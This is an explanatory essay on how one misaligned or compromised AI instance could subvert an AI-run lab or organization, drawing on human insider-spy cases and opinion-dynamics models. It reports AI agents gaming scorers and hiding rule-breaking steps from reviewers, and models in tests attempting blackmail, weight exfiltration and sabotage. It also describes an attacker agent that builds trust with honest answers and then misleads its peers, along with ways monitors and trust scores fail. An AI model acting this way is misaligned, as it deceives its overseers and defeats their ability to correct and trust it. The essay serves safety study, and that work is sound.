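# How One Misaligned AI Instance Could Subvert an AI-Run Organization or Research Pipeline

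## What would it mean for one AI instance to subvert an organization?

An AI-run organization is a laboratory, company or public office in which running copies of AI models do most of the work. The copies divide up tasks, carry them out, write to one another, and approve or reject one another's results. As of December 2026, no major AI laboratory runs entirely this way, though the leading ones already give a good part of their daily work to groups of AI copies. One copy subverts the organization when it pursues a goal the people in charge did not intend and so changes what the organization as a whole does.

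Human institutions have long faced this problem from dishonest clerks and planted spies. With AI, it is less clear what counts as "one member", so the terms need careful definition.

### One copy among many

A model is a trained AI system, defined by its weights (the numbers it learned in training). An instance is one running copy of a model. A laboratory can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, each with its own role, permissions and context. The context is the text an instance has in view, which includes its instructions, the messages it has received and any notes from earlier work. An agent is an instance that uses tools, files and messages to complete a task, rather than only answering questions.

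A model's behavior depends on both its weights and its context, and instances of the same model are only guaranteed to share its weights. Two instances that start out identical can therefore come to behave differently. One might receive a carelessly worded instruction from an operator, read a document in which an outsider has planted orders, inherit a false note in its memory, or be given the one task on which honest work earns a bad score. They can also diverge by chance, since models usually choose their words with some randomness.

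Small deviations of this sort already turn up in practice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set instances of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, to work as automated alignment researchers, meaning agents that design and run experiments on making AI systems behave as intended. Monitoring of 1,601 records of the agents' work turned up cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that a noisy scorer would give it a luckier mark. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. In the remaining records, from agents working under the same rules, the monitoring found nothing of the kind. (It could only count the cheating it caught, so the true share may be higher.)

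The same experiment suggests how a fault could stay with one agent. Each of the five researchers in a run began every round in a fresh session and kept its history in a memory file. A false entry in that file would persist from round to round, but it would reach the other four researchers only if the file's owner also posted it to their shared forum.

A misaligned instance pursues a goal its operators did not intend. A compromised instance serves someone else's purpose, for example because it obeyed planted instructions. The difference matters a great deal when looking for the cause, but less to the instance's colleagues. "Subverted instance" covers both cases and means one bad member inside an otherwise sound organization. If the fault is in the weights, every copy has it, and that description no longer applies.

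### Three kinds of organization, partly built

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an organization as a group of AI agents that have different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. An AI laboratory, an ordinary company and an office that reviews other AIs' work could all meet this definition, but a misaligned instance would have different things to gain from subverting each. It could gain control over the next model in a laboratory, money and customers in a company, and control over the verdicts on other AIs' work in a review office.

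AI laboratories are the furthest along in handing work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Agents there run code on their own and delegate hours of work to other agents. An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge, so one instance often checks what another wrote. People still decide which problems matter and which results to trust. At Google, AI generates three quarters of new code and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

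OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents' share of research work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents worked fewer hours than people. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, and that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

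AI companies plan to automate more of their research than they have so far. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, already considers recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Existing agents already pose risks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

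Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves, which limits how far they can be trusted. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Outside access only partly solves this problem. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic from within for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published conclusions, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, are that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the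 speed-up.

To judge subversion, we would need to know how many consequential decisions go through without a person looking at them. None of the figures above, including those for speed and code share, measures this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by proposing to track oversight and incidents of subversion by AI systems, alongside the extent of automation.

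Ordinary companies are well behind. The closest to an exception is OpenAI's back office, where the legal, finance and recruiting departments moved to majority use of the company's agent, Codex, around April 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter there now generates more than 85% of their AI output through Codex. But OpenAI's staff know the tools unusually well and pay little to use them. Elsewhere, OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* finds that 9% of weekly users at typical firms use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 21% at leading firms and 95% inside OpenAI. Even the high figures mostly describe people directing agents. Companies in which agents direct other agents exist mainly as experiments. Shen and colleagues built two: a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns who email each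 other, and a software team in which a project manager assigns tickets and coders need a peer's approval for their work.

Only parts of the review office exist so far, such as Anthropic's automated code reviewer and the monitors that approved code in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The argument that these parts will grow into whole departments rests on a calculation in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026). Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

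That estimate includes all intermediate reasoning, and someone who reviews only finished work has far less to read. But even if only one token in a thousand needed review, the thousand readers would still face ten times as much as they could read, so AI systems would have to read the work first and summarize it for people. The instance that writes the summaries would then strongly influence what those people know. Automated review is also not very reliable yet, even when no one is trying to fool it. In a retrospective test at Anthropic, the Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

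### Influence as a difference

It would be easy to call an instance influential because it sends many messages, or because something went wrong on its watch. Neither is good evidence. Influence here means a counterfactual difference, the change in an organization's outcome when a subverted instance sits in a role instead of a sound one:

influence = P(bad outcome, subverted instance in the role) − P(bad outcome, sound instance in the role)

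If a committee approves a bad proposal 5% of the time when every member is sound, and 25% of the time when a subverted instance holds one of the seats, that instance's influence is 20 percentage points. Out of 200 bad proposals, the committee would approve about 50 instead of about 10.

One seat can do this much without saying a word. Suppose the committee has three members and decides by majority, and each sound member, judging independently, approves a bad proposal about 13.5% of the time. Two or more of three sound members then err together in about 5% of cases. Replace one of them with a member that always votes yes, and the proposal needs only one of the other two, which happens about 25% of the time. Now let the subverted member argue as well as vote, and suppose its arguments raise each colleague's chance of approving from 13.5% to 30%. The committee approves 51% of the time. Influence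 has gone from 20 points to 46, and talk supplied 26 of them. (The numbers are invented, but the split between what an instance does with its own vote and what it does to other people's votes is real, and experiments can measure it.)

The subtraction matters because organizations can go wrong without a subverted member. Shen and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single agent and to an organization of agents running on the same model, with no planted saboteur. For Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point scale of adherence to the developer's ethical guidelines. Part of that gap arose because single agents more often refused the task outright, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers excluded refusals. They do not claim that every model behaves this way. Still, a harmful proposal from an AI consultancy does not prove that a subverted member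 wrote it, and an experimenter who studies only groups with a bad member cannot tell how much harm that member added.

An instance's influence also depends on both its role and the outcome in question. The same subverted instance might have almost no influence as a search assistant whose findings three others verify, but a great deal as the only reviewer of security changes. Its influence can even be negative, because pushing too hard may put its colleagues on guard and lead the committee to reject bad proposals it would otherwise have approved.

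### Three routes

The simplest way for an instance to change an outcome is to use the permissions that come with its role. A coding agent can write bad code, a project manager can assign work badly, and a reviewer can approve work it should reject. Operators can know the limits of this method in advance because they set the permissions.

An instance can also alter files or data that others rely on, and the damage can outlast the instance. The coders in Shen and colleagues' software team all worked in one codebase. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers read a common survey of earlier methods, and each could extend code that another had posted. A false result in shared material like this can steer the next day's experiments without any agent arguing for it.

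An instance can also persuade its peers to use their own permissions differently. A coder in the software team could not approve its own work, so a bad change needed a second agent's consent. A coder that wins that consent is in effect using the approver's authority, and an operator could not have foreseen this from the coder's list of permissions. The agents that hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer did a modest version of this, though more by withholding information than by arguing.

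Persuasion is the most important route for a single bad instance because it can extend the instance's influence beyond its permissions. An operator can limit what an agent may do by itself, but it is much harder to limit what the agent may persuade others to believe, since the reason for having several agents is to let them exchange information and arguments. However, peers can disagree or stop listening. In the consultancy of Shen and colleagues, when some agents refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. The agents excluded there were the cautious ones, but a subverted instance could be excluded in the same way.

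The boundary between doctored data and persuasion is not sharp. A false test result is simply data when a program reads it, but it is closer to an argument when another agent weighs it before deciding. It counts as persuasion if a second instance, with its own judgment and permissions, had the chance to refuse.

### Failure and subversion

In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. By analogy, a single point of subversion is a part whose capture redirects the system while it keeps running. People usually notice a breakdown quickly, but a redirected system still produces reports and results that look normal.

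Guarding against a single point of failure can create a single point of subversion, and vice versa. If any one of five reviewers can approve a change, work continues even when four of them crash, so no reviewer is a single point of failure. But capturing any one of the five is enough to get a bad change through, so each is a single point of subversion. If all five must approve, one crashed reviewer blocks everything, but no reviewer can push a bad change through on its own vote. This protection holds only as long as the five judge independently. If one of them can persuade the other four, that reviewer is a single point of subversion, even though no table of permissions will show it.

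## What do human insider cases teach about one bad member?

Governments were dealing with officials who secretly worked against their own offices long before AI existed. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) defines an insider as anyone with authorized access to government staff, facilities, information, equipment or networks, and insider threat as the danger that an insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that damages US security. In everyday use, "insider" means only a member who misuses that access.

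Most of this definition fits an AI instance easily. An agent that merges code or reads a client's files has authorized access, because an operator gave it permissions. The harm would be to the organization rather than the country, as in the general definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The phrase "wittingly or unwittingly" fits best, because it makes the definition apply without settling the hard question of whether an AI system intends anything. It also covers compromised instances. The National Insider Threat Task Force warns that adversaries may deceive an employee into serving their aims without knowing it, and planted instructions do roughly the same to an agent.

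The word "person" doesn't fit an AI instance. CISA uses it too, and its January 2026 guidance, as MeriTalk describes it, still deals with malicious people and human error.

The definition is also very broad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* points out that it groups quite different acts together. Applied to AI, it would cover an instance with a hidden goal, an instance obeying a stranger, and an instance that sent a file to the wrong address by mistake. Yet CISA's categories have no clear place for persuasion. CISA defines collusion as insiders working with an outside party, and its examples of negligence include letting someone "piggyback" through a secure entrance. If a colleague talked an honest employee into lending a password, the employee would presumably count as negligent, and the statistics would not record the colleague's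 persuasion.

### What three insiders could change

Ana Montes was the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and spied for Cuba for nearly 17 years, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The FBI believes she was already a fully recruited spy when she started there in 1985, as CNN (2016) reports, and her motive was opposition to US policy.

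Montes gave away secrets, and she also had a chance to shape what her own side believed. Michelle Van Cleave, who headed US counterintelligence when officials completed the damage assessment, testified about both in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare* (2012). She said that Montes had compromised virtually everything the United States knew about Cuba and had been able to influence estimates about Cuba in conversations with colleagues. Van Cleave's opening statement did not name an estimate that had changed.

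Montes had the opportunity to bend US policy in Cuba's favor. After Cuban jets shot down two civilian planes in February 1996, the Pentagon called her in, and for days she helped craft the US response. Each night, according to the Miami Herald, she met her Cuban handler and passed on the details. This proves that she leaked information, but not that she influenced the response to help Cuba. Sixteen months after her September 2001 arrest, officials were still checking whether she had slanted her reports, The Washington Times (2003) reported.

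The dispute is sharpest over a 1998 assessment of the Cuban threat, which found that the direct conventional threat from Cuba's military had decreased. In 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, cited Montes's part in drafting it as a reason to distrust it. But according to the Department of Defense's *Text of Transmittal Letter* (1998), the DIA coordinated the assessment with the CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Intelligence Council and the State Department's intelligence bureau. This could have limited her influence by giving four other bodies a chance to object, or spread it if they deferred to her as the DIA's senior specialist on Cuba.

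An assessment written after Montes had gone offers a rough test of her influence. Arms Control Wonk's *New Assessment of Cuban BW Effort* argued that if the new document stressed that Cuba's biological facilities could serve both civilian and military ends, as the press suggested, it would be almost identical to the 1998 report. The conclusion apparently stayed the same after someone else took her place, which is about as close as history gets to measuring one person's influence. I would treat this as only weak evidence against the idea that Montes alone invented the mild view of Cuba's weapons work, because the comparison relied on a newspaper's description and concerned only biological weapons, and the new authors may have inherited years of her analysis.

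Robert Hanssen did far more damage by stealing information than through his influence at the FBI. He spied intermittently from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, mostly while working in the bureau's Soviet counterintelligence branch. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) found that he had betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. But he was a mediocre agent and a poor manager, and his colleagues did not especially listen to him. While he ran a headquarters unit in the early 1990s, field offices complained that he rejected too high a share of their proposals for investigations. The inspector general listed this as a management failing rather than sabotage, though the two would be hard to tell apart from the outside.

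Hanssen avoided detection largely because other people supplied or accepted innocent explanations. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor dismissed the concern. Hanssen broke into his colleagues' hard drives, then reported the break-in himself as a demonstration of weak computer security, and nobody questioned his explanation. Years later, when technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he told the security manager that he had needed it to connect to a color printer. None of this went into his personnel or security file, so no one could see the incidents together.

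The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes. Managers with serious doubts about the case often deferred to the staff working on it. This bad group decision helped Hanssen enormously, but he didn't argue for it. He discovered the investigation by searching the FBI's computer system. The fact that he benefited from the decision doesn't show that he influenced it.

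Hanssen's colleagues lent him their access at least once. In 1993 he approached a Russian military intelligence officer, and he asked other FBI employees to run computer searches on the man. They had legitimate access, and Hanssen was a unit chief. The searches were a minor part of the case, but they show that an insider may need little persuasion to get help when the request seems routine and colleagues have no reason to ask what it is for.

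*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists Terry Childs as an insider because he was San Francisco's principal network engineer and denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. He needed neither secrecy nor help, and the network kept running throughout. His influence came entirely from access that no one else had, and a second administrator with the same access would have removed most of it.

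### Warning signs and lone actors

Individual cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, since the best-known ones are extreme. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan tried to draw general lessons in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), written mainly for people who guard nuclear materials, and presented them as mistakes to avoid. Managers assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organizations. They trust background checks too much, rely on a single safeguard, or assume that staff follow the security rules. They also expect colleagues to read warning signs correctly, when colleagues often explain them away. One of the guide's examples is Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. People around him had noticed alarming behavior for years, but his superiors kept promoting him.

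Montes fits the pattern as well as Hanssen does. According to OnCubaNews' *Heroes, moles and villains. On the case of Ana Belén Montes* (2023), a colleague's suspicion of her stayed on file for four years while she collected awards and had a promotion pending. *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a training aid from the Pentagon's information systems agency (DISA), attributes employees' silence to lack of training and reluctance to turn in a co-worker.

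A third reason is that most warning signs are innocent. According to DISA's *Insider Threat* (2024), known US spies had shown behavior of security concern 80% of the time. (The agency takes this from a single report and doesn't give the number of spies.) Suppose an agency employs 10,000 people, five of them spies, and 5% of the honest staff also behave in some worrying way. Four spies then show warning signs, and so do about 500 honest employees. A supervisor who dismisses every warning will be right more than 99% of the time, though after an arrest only the spy's warning signs will seem to matter. The 5% is my assumption, but the result hardly depends on it because honest staff far outnumber spies.

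Larger collections of cases suggest that most insiders act alone. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings and colleagues, 2012), from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 80 frauds in US financial firms, 67 of them by insiders. Most involved no collusion, and when there was collusion, the partner was usually outside the firm. The UK government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure studied about 120 insider cases for its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) and found that 76% of the insiders had started on their own initiative, while only 6% had joined the organization intending to abuse their access. Montes was therefore an unusual insider, and Hanssen, who volunteered to Soviet intelligence, was a more typical one.

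Both samples contain only insiders who were caught. The CERT cases came largely from Secret Service files, so frauds that banks handled quietly were unlikely to appear there. A group whose members vouch for each other may also be harder to catch than a single thief, which would make collusion look rarer than it is. Bunn and Sagan warn against treating conspiracies as impossible. In these studies, an insider who acted "alone" had no knowing accomplices but may have had unwitting help. The employees who ran Hanssen's searches would not count as colluders, although he used their access.

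For AI organizations, I take from these cases that one bad member can do great harm over many years without recruiting anyone. But investigators have rarely measured directly how far one member shifted other people's decisions, because stolen documents and lost money are much easier to count.

### Are AI instances insiders?

In a memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argue that AI models already meet the definition of an insider in every respect except the word "person". An insider needs authorized access, and AI models now have it even on classified networks of the US Department of War, whose AI platform, GenAI.mil, has passed 1.3 million users. An insider must also be able to do harm with that access, and in tests models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy their own weights out of a system,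 and secretly used tools that were off limits. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff, and that existing insider programs leave a gap because they were designed for people.

The argument about access is strong. The evidence about conduct mostly shows what models can do under adversarial testing, and the memorandum cautions that they may not behave the same way in deployment. The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" reasonably describes the harm an agent could do with a given set of permissions. But it overstates the overall similarity, because the methods employers use to vet, deter and remove bad employees depend on features of people that AI instances lack.

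*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes this argument more carefully. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity". They sort protective measures into those taken before trusting someone, such as vetting, those taken afterward, such as monitoring, and the governance that supports both. They think the same principles would apply to AI, but admit that many personnel security customs have little solid evidence behind them and that nobody yet knows what early warning signs to look for in an AI.

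Calling an AI an insider matters in practice because companies protect themselves from outsiders and insiders very differently. A social network has to stop its users from reading each other's private messages whatever they type, so it uses fixed, automatic barriers. It can't do the same to its engineers, because they need to change the code that enforces those barriers. Instead, one engineer reviews another's changes or gives a second approval for a dangerous command. This is slow and takes skilled labor, but it can work because there are far fewer engineers than users, and because an engineer caught trying to get around the rules will probably be fired.

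Some researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, argue that AI workers combine the difficulties of securing a system against insiders and against outside users. To do an engineer's job, they will need something like an engineer's broad access, which is hard to secure with fixed barriers. There may also be as many AI workers as there are users, too many for human reviewers to keep up with. On this view, security teams that plan to confine AI workers to a small, locked-down interface are treating them as outsiders, even though their jobs will require the access of insiders.

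Many people who run computer systems disagree. They see AI as another automation tool, whose access can be limited to what its task requires. An AI agent can request permission a thousand times a day, for one database field at a time, whereas a human developer would quit if made to work that way. It can also read the documentation for a new task in moments, so there is less reason to give it standing access to everything it might need. Companies already keep most of their staff away from the accounts and the live databases, if only because an honest mistake there is expensive, and they could divide AI work the same way. For example, one agent could write code in a sealed test environment and a different one could approve it.

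This reply seems right for much routine work. It is less convincing for broad tasks, such as finding a fault that could be anywhere in a large system. An agent with narrow permissions would have to keep stopping until someone granted it more, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to widen them permanently. No one has published a measurement of how much useful work agents can still do when their access is limited this way, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

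Limiting each role's access also does little to prevent persuasion. An intelligence analyst has a narrow formal role, which is to read reports, write assessments and talk to other analysts. If Van Cleave is right that Montes influenced colleagues, Montes did not need broader permissions to do it.

### Safeguards that weaken and safeguards that improve

Dismissal is the clearest example of a human safeguard that works less well on AI. An operator can stop an AI instance in seconds, faster than anyone can fire an employee. But a new instance with the same memory file and instructions may well repeat the behavior, and if the fault is in the model itself, replacing the instance achieves nothing. Managers will be reluctant to withdraw the model, because if 100 agents run on it, they all stop, whereas a company that dismisses one of its 100 human developers loses only 1% of them.

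The threat of prosecution has no counterpart for an AI agent. US agencies must require cleared employees to sign an agreement that the government can use their network activity against them in criminal proceedings, but this warning deters only someone who fears prosecution. That fear matters, since the inspector general listed Hanssen's belief that he could "get away with it" among his reasons for starting to spy. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent, because an agent whose session ends tonight usually doesn't have the career or the good opinion of colleagues that an employee risks by cutting corners. Much of what insider programs examine, such as foreign travel, personal finances, and polygraph results, doesn't exist for an AI.

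The largest potential advantage of AI organizations over human ones is logging. An agent's messages, file changes and commands all pass through software that can record them, whereas nobody recorded what Montes told her colleagues in the corridor. But even a complete log is only useful if someone reads it. The FBI's computer system could have revealed Hanssen's searches for his own name and address, but the bureau did not review its audit trails unless there was already an allegation of wrongdoing. Such habits take time to change. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that a follow-up four years after the inspector general's review found the FBI's system security better but still incomplete. AI reviewers could read far more of the log than people can, but the organization would then be relying on more instances that might make mistakes or be fooled.

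An operator can also do something no employer can do with a person, which is to end an instance's session and restart it from a state known to be clean. This removes a planted instruction or false belief that existed only in the instance's context. It does not remove code that others have already built on or a false result that has reached a shared forum, and it requires knowing when the trouble began.

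An AI laboratory can expose a model to the same temptation thousands of times before giving it any real access, and vary the details to see which ones matter. The FBI could set its trap for Hanssen only once, and only after it already suspected him, when it offered him a senior post at headquarters in late 2000 so that it could watch him more closely. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing of models in settings that match their intended use, along with continuous monitoring. The main weakness of such testing is that a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

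Repeatable tests can also measure influence directly. With AI agents, an experimenter can run the same meeting a thousand times with a sound instance and a thousand times with a subverted one in the same role, then compare the decisions. Nobody can rerun the 1998 assessment of Cuba with an honest analyst in Montes's place to see whether it would come out differently.

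## What does the mathematics of group opinion predict for one unyielding agent?

Mathematical models of group opinion describe how members change their views by listening to one another. Statisticians and sociologists built them for human groups, decades before language models existed. They leave out almost everything about a real conversation and reduce each member's view to a number or a choice between two options. This makes the models simple enough to solve exactly, so we can work out how far one member who never gives way will move the others, and what that depends on.

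### Averaging, and why position matters

The best-known rule comes from the American statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent holds a view between 0 and 1, for example its confidence that a piece of code is safe to release. In every round it replaces that view with a weighted average of the views it can see, usually including its own:

new view of agent i = w(i,1) × view of agent 1 + w(i,2) × view of agent 2 + …

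Here w(i,2) is the weight agent i gives to agent 2, and each agent's weights add up to 1. An agent at 0.2 that gives equal weight to itself and to a colleague at 0.8 moves to 0.5.

If every agent can reach every other through some chain of listeners, and each gives some weight to its own view, the group eventually agrees. It settles on a weighted average of the starting views, and an agent's influence is its weight in that average. An agent with 10% of the influence raises the final view by 0.1 if it starts at 1 instead of 0.

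If ten agents each give equal weight to everyone's opinion, including their own, all ten hold the average of the starting opinions after one round, so each has 10% of the influence. Suppose the same ten instead form a star, in which one hub hears everyone and nine leaves hear only the hub and themselves. When links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to everyone it hears, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, counting itself. That number is 10 for the hub and 2 for each leaf, for a total of 28. The hub therefore has 10/28 of the influence, or about 36%, and each leaf has about 7%.

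In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), Mossel and Tamuz explain this by treating the averaging rule as a random walk. A token moves repeatedly from its current holder to an agent that the holder listens to, chosen at random according to the weights. In the long run, the share of time the token spends with each agent equals that agent's influence. In the star, the token keeps returning to the hub because the leaves can pass it only to the hub.

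Suppose the hub starts at 1 and the leaves at 0. After one round, the hub drops to 0.1 because the nine leaves outweigh it, while each leaf rises to 0.5. After two rounds, the leaves are at 0.3 and the hub is back up to 0.46, because the leaves are now repeating its earlier view. The swings shrink, and everyone settles at about 0.36. In an AI organization, the natural hub is a coordinator that divides work among other agents, especially if those agents rarely talk to each other.

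### One agent that never moves

An honest hub still takes other agents' opinions into account. Suppose instead that one agent holds the opinion 1 and gives all its weight to itself, while the other nine keep averaging. Every round pulls the nine toward 1 and nothing pulls them back, so they all converge to 1. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) stress in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that an agent needs neither competence nor a high reputation to have this effect.

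The stubborn agent's position in the network affects how fast the group gives in. If everyone hears everyone, the other nine agents' opinions move from 0 to about 0.65 in ten rounds. If the stubborn agent is the hub of a star, the leaves pass 0.99 by the seventh round. If it is a leaf, the other leaves reach only about 0.3 after ten rounds. A real discussion may end before a slow takeover is complete.

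The trouble with this result is that it requires agents to forget. An agent that ran the tests itself and watched them fail would, after enough rounds, become certain that the code was safe. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule that keeps each agent partly anchored to its starting view:

new view = (1 − s) × own starting view + s × average of peers' current views

The agent's susceptibility, s, is the weight it gives to its peers' views relative to its own starting view. For a language model, the starting view represents what the agent concluded on its own from its training, its instructions and the evidence it has.

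Take ten agents again, each listening equally to the other nine. Nine start at 0, and one stubborn agent holds 1. Each of the nine has eight peers who share its current view, x, and one at 1, so its peers average (8x + 1)/9. Its own starting view adds nothing because it is 0. When the views stop moving,

x = s(8x + 1)/9, which gives x = s/(9 − 8s).

The nine settle at 0.1 when s = 0.5 and at 0.5 when s = 0.9. When s = 1, they are no longer anchored to their initial opinions and end at 1, as under DeGroot's rule.

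Most of the danger is near the top of the scale, because colleagues also pass the stubborn agent's influence on to each other. The agent's direct effect on each colleague is s/9, or about 0.06 when s is 0.5 and 0.1 when s is 0.9. But each colleague also hears eight others who have been pushed in the same direction. This makes the total effect nearly twice the direct effect at s = 0.5 and five times the direct effect at s = 0.9. At s = 0.9, most of what a colleague hears in favor of the bad idea comes from other honest colleagues.

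The same calculation for a star network shows how much the stubborn agent's influence depends on its position. In the table, one of ten agents keeps its view fixed at 1 and the rest start at 0. The figures are the views the other agents settle on or, when the stubborn agent is a leaf, the views the other leaves settle on.

| Susceptibility | Everyone connected | Stubborn hub | Stubborn leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
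| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding sound agents helps a lot in the first column. At s = 0.9, one stubborn agent moves 99 connected colleagues to only 0.08, and 999 to less than 0.01. Adding them doesn't help in the hub column, because the leaves still hear only from the hub.

Adding members also stops helping if the stubborn agent gets more than its share of attention. Suppose it writes so much, or so persuasively, that every colleague gives it a tenth of the total weight they give to others, however many others there are. At s = 0.9 the group then settles at about 0.47, whether it has a hundred members or a million. So to learn whether a large organization dilutes one bad instance, an operator has to find out whose messages the other agents read and act on.

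### Do language models follow the formula?

Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin–Johnsen rule on groups of four, six or eight agents, one of them an attacker. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool. Each agent first answered alone, then spent ten rounds reading its neighbors' messages and reporting how likely it thought each answer was. The researchers instructed the attacker to defend a wrong answer throughout. They did not tell the agents to average anything, and they fitted the rule to the reported probabilities afterwards.

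The formula accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' views, depending on the language model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted it to the data through round seven and used it to forecast the last three rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. These forecasts were fairly easy, because views usually settled within ten rounds and there was little movement left to predict.

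The test of position is more informative. Abedini and colleagues took only questions that all the sound agents ended up answering correctly without an attacker, and counted how often an agent that started with the right answer finished with a wrong one when an attacker was present. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub of a star, 33% when everyone was connected, and 24% when the attacker was a leaf, which is the order the formula predicts.

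The formula predicts the sizes of the effects less well. If we treat the hub result as a susceptibility of 0.65, the formula for six agents gives about 0.27 for the connected group and 0.14 for the leaf. The comparison is loose because a share of changed answers is not the same as an average view. Still, the attackers in the weaker positions did better than they would if every agent got equal attention, perhaps because a confident, persistent agent gets more.

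Making the group larger or its sound agents more stubborn generally lowered the attacker's success. But more agents use more computing power, and stubborn agents find it hard to agree even when agreement would be right. The researchers therefore proposed adjusting how much agents trust each other. The system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers and attaches the score to its messages, and the other agents are instructed to follow trusted peers over a simple majority.

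Ten warm-up questions cut the attacker's success from 19% to 2% with GPT-5 mini, and from 22% to 3% with Qwen3-235B. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions honestly and attacked only afterwards, its success with GPT-5 mini rose to 83%, far higher than with no defense, because its colleagues had instructions to believe it. Also scoring a random fifth of the later questions cut this to 35%, still above the original 19%. With Qwen3-235B, the same change cut the rate from 61% to 8%, below the original 22%.

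A trust score of this kind would have rated Ana Montes highly, since she received awards while she was spying. It also requires a steady supply of questions whose answers the owner already knows, and a laboratory doing new research has few of these. The defense seems useful against an agent that is often wrong, but risky if the agent answers correctly until it reaches the decision it intends to change.

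Other experiments cast doubt on the assumption that agents average their opinions. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that connected agents usually reach agreement, but that the view they agree on barely depends on their initial views. It depends more on the subject and the language model's own biases. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured an agent's confidence in a claim before and after showing it a peer's view, 73,080 times across eight small language models. Agents sometimes moved past their peer's position or away from it, which no weighted average can do.

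Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. How well connected the network was explained almost none of the variation in their final views. With four of the eight language models, the populations became confident of false claims regardless of the network's structure. A small drift in each exchange is enough to cause this. If every round raises the average view by 0.01, a group that starts at 0.2 reaches certainty in 80 rounds. A saboteur pushing the same false claim would have almost no influence, because the group would have believed it anyway.

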